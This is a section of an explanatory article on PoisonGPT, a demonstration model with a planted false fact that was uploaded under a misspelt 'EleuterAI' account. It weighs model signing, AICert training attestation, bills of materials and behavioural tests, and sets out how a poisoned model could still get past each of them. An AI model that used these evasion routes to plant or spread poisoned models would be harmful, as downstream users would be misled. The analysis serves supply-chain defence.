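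## Whether signatures and records of origin would have stopped it

In October 2023, three months after PoisonGPT, Google proposed on its security blog that AI developers sign their models, as software companies sign programs. It wrote that signatures "make attacks similar to PoisonGPT detectable", because a tampered model would either fail verification or be traceable to whoever signed it. Google agreed with Mithril that inspecting a model is not enough to show whether someone has planted bad behaviour in it.

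A model fails verification when someone changes its files after their maker has signed them. Mithril published its own files from its own account and could have signed them itself. Google's claim therefore applies to PoisonGPT only if users check who signed the model.

### How model signing works

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard format. Google, NVIDIA, HiddenLayer and others drew it up through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The signing program computes a hash of every file in the model, including the weights and configuration files, and lists the hashes in a manifest. It then signs the manifest with a private key that only the signer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. If someone later changes a single weight,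 the hash of the file containing it no longer matches the manifest. If someone used ROME to edit a signed copy of GPT-J, the edited model would fail this check, however well it did on benchmarks.

Many developers don't want to manage keys, so Google and its partners recommend Sigstore, a set of tools that ties a signature to an ordinary login. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the steps. The developer logs in through OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one service confirm a user's identity to another. Sigstore issues a certificate that names this identity and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log, where a company can notice if a rogue employee signs something in its name. The developer then uploads the model with the certificate and proof of the log entry, so users can still check the signature after the certificate expires.

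After downloading the model, the user runs a verification command, which recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. The user must also supply the signer's expected identity and the login service that confirms it. IBM's *Signature verification* gives Granite.Preview@ibm.com as the identity for the company's Granite models. If someone else signed the files, the command reports a failure even if the signature itself is valid.

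### What a signature would have shown

Anyone can sign a model, including one that somebody else made. PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, the page from which developers install the signing library, includes an example that downloads a translation model published by Google, signs it, and verifies it against the address "myemail@gmail.com". The signature is valid even though the signer had no part in training the model.

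Mithril could have signed PoisonGPT in the same way. A school's developer who left out the "h" and then ran the verification command would have discovered the mistake if they had copied the expected identity from EleutherAI's own website, because the command would have failed. With the identity from the impostor's page, the command would have succeeded and made the fake look more trustworthy. Leaving PoisonGPT unsigned would not have seemed odd either, because the real GPT-J came out in 2021, four years before the first stable version of the signing library.

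Experience with ordinary software suggests that many users would not have checked at all. Ryan (2026), in *Package managers have an integrity problem*, tested whether 25 package managers, the programs developers use to download and install code, would detect malicious code that a repository had added to legitimate packages. Only two verified every package they downloaded. Signatures were common, but the programs often skipped verification or had no code for it.

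In 2023, Google proposed building verification into the software that loads models, so that users don't have to remember to do it. This would fix the neglect Ryan found, but an automatic check still needs to know which signer to expect. If it takes the account name from the address the user typed, a signature from "EleuterAI" will pass when the user has typed "EleuterAI". A school could avoid this by keeping a list of signers it trusts and rejecting everyone else. Such a list would have stopped PoisonGPT, but so would a list of trusted account names, without any cryptography.

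Signatures are more useful when someone has replaced the files under a model's correct name. Google pointed out that they discourage a hub's owner from swapping models and protect users if someone breaks into the hub. After an intrusion into part of its infrastructure in July 2026, Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models. Users had to take its word for this unless a model's maker had signed the files. Signatures could also help with the abandoned accounts that Unit 42 re-registered, because taking over an old account name does not give an attacker the original maker's login.

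A release can carry a correct signature from the right company and still be harmful. Pearcy (2025), in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, gives the example of the SolarWinds attack, in which tampered software went undetected for months partly because it carried a valid signature. In its post on the library's first stable version, Google said that users can trust a signed model if the infrastructure that trained it was trustworthy.

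### AICert and its later history

Mithril Security's product, AICert, was meant to supply the evidence about training that a signature lacks. The company's *AICert tech overview* describes a process in which the rented machine's Trusted Platform Module records hashes of the software, the training inputs and the resulting weights, and the cloud provider signs the recorded values. A user's copy of AICert can confirm that a genuine module produced the values and that the expected software was running, but the user has to inspect the hashes of the inputs and outputs by hand.

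AICert has to record a model's training as it happens, so it could not have certified GPT-J afterward. Its first full version could not have certified a new model of that kind either because, as Millet acknowledged, it covered only fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). In July 2023 neither EleutherAI's model nor the fake would have had a certificate, so the school could not have used a missing certificate to tell them apart.

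If certificates had been routine, users could have detected PoisonGPT, because the hash of the edited weights would not have matched any certificate for the original GPT-J. But an attacker could instead have fine-tuned GPT-J on text saying that Gagarin landed on the moon. AICert would have issued a valid certificate for that training, and someone would have had to read the data to find the false claim.

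An attacker could also have edited the base model first and then certified some harmless fine-tuning on top of it. Mithril Security's code instructions require developers to specify the exact version of the base model, so the certificate would have correctly recorded a model from "EleuterAI", and the user would again have had to notice the missing "h".

AICert removes the need to take a developer's word about how a model was trained, but users have to trust the cloud provider and AICert's own code instead. When Mithril and the Future of Life Institute presented it in July 2024, no outside party had audited it and nobody had tested its robustness. It ran only on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the training data had to be publicly available online.

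Mithril released AICert as open-source code, but the project seems to have stalled as a proof of concept. Its documentation continued to warn against using it in production. By May 2025 the code repository had 15 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, and nobody had added to it since 25 June 2024. Mithril had meanwhile moved on to LaVague, a tool for building AI agents that carry out tasks on websites, according to The French Tech Journal. The Paris AI start-up H Company quietly bought Mithril in 2024. In Sifted's *Secretive AI startup H Company releases series of new agents* (2025), H's chief executive, Charles Kantor, said the company had wanted Mithril for its security work and its staff.

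### The defences compared

Two further proposals rely on documentation. Hugging Face wanted model makers to publish their training data, and OWASP recommends a signed AI bill of materials, as SC Media's *OWASP's cure for a sick AI supply chain* explains. A signature shows who wrote the list and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the list is accurate. Mithril and the Future of Life Institute called the inability to check such a list a "huge security hole" and offered AICert as the solution.

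The table shows whether each defence would have protected a developer who typed "EleuterAI" by mistake in July 2023. It generously assumes that the defence was already in common use.

| Defence | What the developer would have seen | When it would have exposed the fake |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | A valid signature from the impostor, or none | If the developer compared the signer with an identity obtained from EleutherAI |
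| Proof of training (AICert) | No certificate for the edited weights, or a valid one for a poisoned training run | If the developer insisted on a certificate and somebody examined the data and base model it listed |
| Published training data | An accurate description of the Pile | Never, because Mithril made its edit after training |
| AI bill of materials | A list written by the impostor, which could leave out the edit | Only if the impostor gave itself away, or the developer noticed the misspelt name in the list |
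| Behavioural tests | Normal scores on general benchmarks | If a question about the moon landing was on the test |

Of these defences, only behavioural testing could have exposed the false fact without any information about the publisher. A bill of materials is more useful after an attack than before one. A school that kept a list of its models could have found its copy of the "EleuterAI" model as soon as it heard that Hugging Face had disabled the model's page.

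None of the five would have kept Mithril from registering the name. A hub that compared new account names with those of well-known publishers could have caught the missing "h" before anyone downloaded the model, without examining the weights.

### What companies have built since

NVIDIA was the first large publisher to sign its models routinely. It has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the OpenSSF library on 4 April, and the OMS specification followed on 25 June.

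NGC marks these models with a "Signed" badge, and users can check them against NVIDIA's public certificate. Having only one company's certificate to check makes impersonation difficult. A valid signature shows that NVIDIA released the files, but not that they match what the original developer produced. For example, NVIDIA's illustration shows the badge on Llama 3.1, which Meta made, so users have to rely on NVIDIA for the assurance that the files match Meta's.

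Kaggle, a Google-owned site where data scientists share models and data, had made less progress on signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes signing as "integrated" into Kaggle but also calls the work a prototype and an experiment. Pearcy, writing less than a week later, reported that Google was still prototyping it. In this design, the hub automatically signs each model during upload, using the uploader's account identity, then displays a "signed" status.

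The hub's access controls would stop an outsider from signing on behalf of EleutherAI's account, but the owner of an account called "EleuterAI" would get a genuine signature for that account and the same "signed" label. OpenSSF therefore overstated the benefit when it concluded that users would no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or from "a spoofed account". Users who took the label as a sign of approval would be easier to fool than before. The label would have to show the signer's name prominently, and users who had already overlooked the misspelling could overlook it again.

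An older and more limited Hugging Face feature lets publishers sign each commit (a recorded change to a repository) with a tool called GPG. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that the site shows a "Verified" badge if the signature matches a key the publisher has added to the account and the key's email address matches the account's. Mithril could have met both conditions for "EleuterAI" with any email address it controlled.

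Commit signing is optional on Hugging Face, and *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) found signed commits in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. Outsiders also had trouble checking the signatures because Hugging Face did not make its users' public keys available. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) had to rely on the labels on the company's website instead.

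In July 2026, Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* listed commit signing, two-factor authentication and several scanners for malicious files among the Hub's security features, but not OMS signatures. The late October and early November updates in Releasebot's *Hugging Face Release Notes* (2026) did not add them. Hugging Face therefore appears not to require signed models or display model signatures, apart from the badge on commits. Publishers can still place a signature file beside the weights for users to verify, as IBM does, though IBM describes its model signing as experimental.

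Hugging Face made it harder for thieves to take over a genuine account. Developers' automated systems can now publish models without storing a long-lived password, a change announced in *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026). Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, discusses the same arrangement for ordinary software and warns that an attacker who compromises the automated system can still publish a malicious release. The change would not affect impostors, because they publish from their own accounts.

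### Whether PoisonGPT caused any of this

Google's 2023 post is the best evidence that PoisonGPT influenced work on signing, because it names PoisonGPT and offers a remedy. But the work may have begun before PoisonGPT. Google said the effort was already underway, had already published tools for it, and described it as a continuation of earlier projects with OpenSSF, without saying when work on models had begun. The post does show that within three months Google considered PoisonGPT a useful example of the problem.

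The 2025 announcements by Google, OpenSSF, Sigstore and NVIDIA do not mention PoisonGPT. OpenSSF wrote in its launch post that its working group had developed the project "in the past year", so the joint effort dates from about 2024. Software companies had other reasons to care about signing long before that. The 2024 study of four registries examined whether attacks such as NotPetya in 2017 and SolarWinds in 2020, or a US executive order in May 2021, had led more developers to sign their work. Hugging Face also introduced commit signing before PoisonGPT, and attributes it to business customers' needs and a wish for secure benchmarks.

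MITRE (2023) announced its PoisonGPT case study in November 2023 and mentioned in the same press release that its community was sharing information on model signing and AI bills of materials, but it did not connect the two. Similarly, OWASP's recommendations use PoisonGPT to illustrate a risk that other incidents also illustrate. Such citations probably helped keep attention on the subject, but they don't show that anyone built a tool because of Mithril.

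Millet wrote, without giving evidence, that Anthropic's research on "sleeper agents", models trained to switch to bad behaviour after appearing safe, had built on Mithril's findings. Mithril later described AICert as a response to PoisonGPT, but the dates cast doubt on this. It created the AICert repository on 4 July 2023, two days after uploading the surviving copy of the altered model and before the blog post had begun to circulate.
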